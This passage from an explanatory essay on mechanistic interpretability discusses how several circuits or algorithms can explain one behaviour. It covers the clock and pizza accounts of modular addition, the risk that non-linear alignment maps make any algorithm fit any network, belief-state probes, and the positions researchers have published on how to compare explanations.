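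The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. If ten connections make no difference to the output, a circuit can include or omit each of them, which gives 1,024 perfect circuits with the same working parts. But spare connections don't explain why two different algorithms both passed the interchange test.

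### Multiple circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search for circuits and compare the results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences matter. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits'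 performance. The method could also detect real differences in function, as it did in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, where the circuits differed in both function and structure.

On this evidence, a search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs, and the mechanism is whatever they share. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) took the same measurement on its own alternative circuits and found they were not interchangeable. The result may depend on the task or on the model's certainty. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

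### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. After training, the numbers' embeddings lay on circles, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of this task. On a circle where consecutive numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the number $a$ sits at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$.

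A network can use such a circle in at least two ways. The clock algorithm adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which only requires adding:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

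All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 both times. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite, so their midpoint is near the centre. It fails for exact opposites because their midpoint is always at the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although the sums are 8 and 10.

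Zhong and colleagues concluded that a transformer with ordinary attention used the clock, while one with constant attention weights used the pizza. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. A single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy, but three circles with different spacings gave 91 per cent, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

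This case seems to support the argument against circuit accounts, since the two networks use different algorithms for the same task. But it also shows the limits of studying representations alone. A researcher who found only the circle would be right that both networks have it, but would not know which algorithm either one used.

Later work disputes that there were two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and the pizza as low-level variants of a single, more abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), concluding that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had added the angles, these inputs should have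 formed a circle. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm requires.

A further measurement could decide between the two circuit accounts, which is encouraging. But whether all the networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the result was a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions here. They count the disc and the torus as one family because flattening the torus gives the disc. Someone studying exactly which sums a damaged network would get wrong might prefer to count them separately.

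### Aligning any algorithm with any network

An interchange intervention requires a map that shows where in the activations each variable of the algorithm is. Distributed alignment search restricts this map to a linear one, although the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it.

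The central assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then do the following:

1. Identify the input from the activations.
2. Work out what value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and store it in a coordinate of its own.
3. After a researcher swaps that coordinate, translate the result back into activations from which the later layers produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

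The last step requires suitable activations to exist, so the proof also assumes that every layer has activations leading to each possible output. The result comes entirely from the map, so we learn nothing from the test about how the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. They used sentences about two people, like those in the indirect-object study, and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. When the map was nonlinear, language models with random weights passed the interchange test perfectly, although they could not do the task.

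Two results make the problem less serious. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so it had not found anything general. And linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had been fully trained, with their scores roughly following the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps are the right ones but write that they cannot justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

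### Whether belief accounts have the same problem

An unrestricted probe can find belief states as easily as an unrestricted map can find an algorithm. If a network gives every context different activations, a lookup table with one entry per context would recover the whole Mess3 fractal, even if the network is untrained. The original result is informative because the probe was linear and had few parameters. Claims that a network encodes beliefs therefore depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, just as causal abstraction does.

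Belief accounts have an advantage when the source is known, because researchers can derive the expected geometry from theory before they look at the network. They can also check whether the geometry of a wrong source fits equally well, and for the Bloch Walk it did not. This advantage mostly disappears with ordinary text, which has no known source.

The belief state itself is also less ambiguous than a circuit. Many generators can produce the same data, but they all imply the same probabilities for future data. Méloux and colleagues found nothing comparable that their algorithms shared beyond the behaviour itself. However, the belief state is unique because it leaves open how the network computes it. A claim that the network stores the belief in a certain place and updates it by certain steps is as open to alternative explanations as any circuit account.

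### Comparing interpretations without stating them

If one behaviour has many valid interpretations, it may be easier to tell whether two networks share an interpretation than to say what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test creates variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour, then checks whether a variant's activations resemble those of the network it came from more closely than those of the other network. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.

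If the two networks work in the same way, each check should be a coin flip. With two checks per round and $s$ of them favouring the parent over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

This is 1 when half of the checks favour the parent and 0 when all of them do.

Sun and Toneva first built 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, each using one of six known methods. Four methods sort the numbers and two count them. Scores were high between networks that use the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and were about 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test can detect partial similarity. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

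The method needs an existing circuit to identify which components are safe to alter. It also measures similarity by comparing representations linearly, so it depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned. Still, it combines the two approaches in practice, using the circuit to produce variants and the geometry of the activations to determine whether they match.

Hu and colleagues offer rules of inference instead of a test. They ask researchers to treat the choice between neurons, circuits and geometry as a hypothesis, and to separate four claims that people often merge: that information is present, that the network uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components depend on each other. They then ask researchers to look for what stays the same across conditions, and to remember that every result depends on how it was measured.

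Many of the examples come from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other circuits, so it was a poor guide to the region's own role. Ablating an attention head raises the same problem. By these rules, the original Mess3 result established that the belief was present, and later interventions and an analysis of the weights addressed the rest.

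### Published positions

The founders of Simplex do not present belief states as a replacement for circuits. Riechers told Filan that computational mechanics could be "something like a language for bridging between mechanism and behavior", and that finding a circuit for Bayesian updating was a natural next step. Shai thought it would be a mistake to equate belief states with features, which he regards as the pieces a network uses to build the belief geometry. They complain that the field lacks theory. Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that its approach is "often highly empirical" and that researchers are often unsure whether their findings apply beyond the cases they tested.

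The circuit researchers at Anthropic have moved some way towards geometric explanations. Gurnee and colleagues criticise their own group's attribution graphs for a "complexity tax", but they still identify the attention heads that carry out the computation in their geometric account.

Other researchers judge an explanation by what one can do with it. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic" orientation, which aims at safety interventions, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims at complete understanding. The difference matters in disputes about interventions on subspaces. Critics objected that these interventions may work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders answered that the resulting explanations still predict and control behaviour. That answer is sufficient for someone who only needs control, but not for someone who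 needs to know how the network will behave without intervention.

Philosophers of explanation divide in a similar way. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the purposes of the person asking for it. Pluralists such as Angela Potochnik hold that the world is too complex for one complete explanation, so several can coexist if they serve different aims. Pluralism fits the relation between predictive and circuit accounts well. It helps less with the exclusive-or network, because Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the method fixed and still found explanations that contradict each other. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations. They leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

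Hu and colleagues call the various approaches to interpretability "not mutually exclusive". Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly expect mechanistic interpretability and a mathematical theory of training to complement each other, as the biology and physics of deep learning. Such a theory would address why training produces one network rather than another that predicts almost equally well. Neither belief states nor circuits answer this question, because belief states describe the best possible predictor and circuits describe a finished network.
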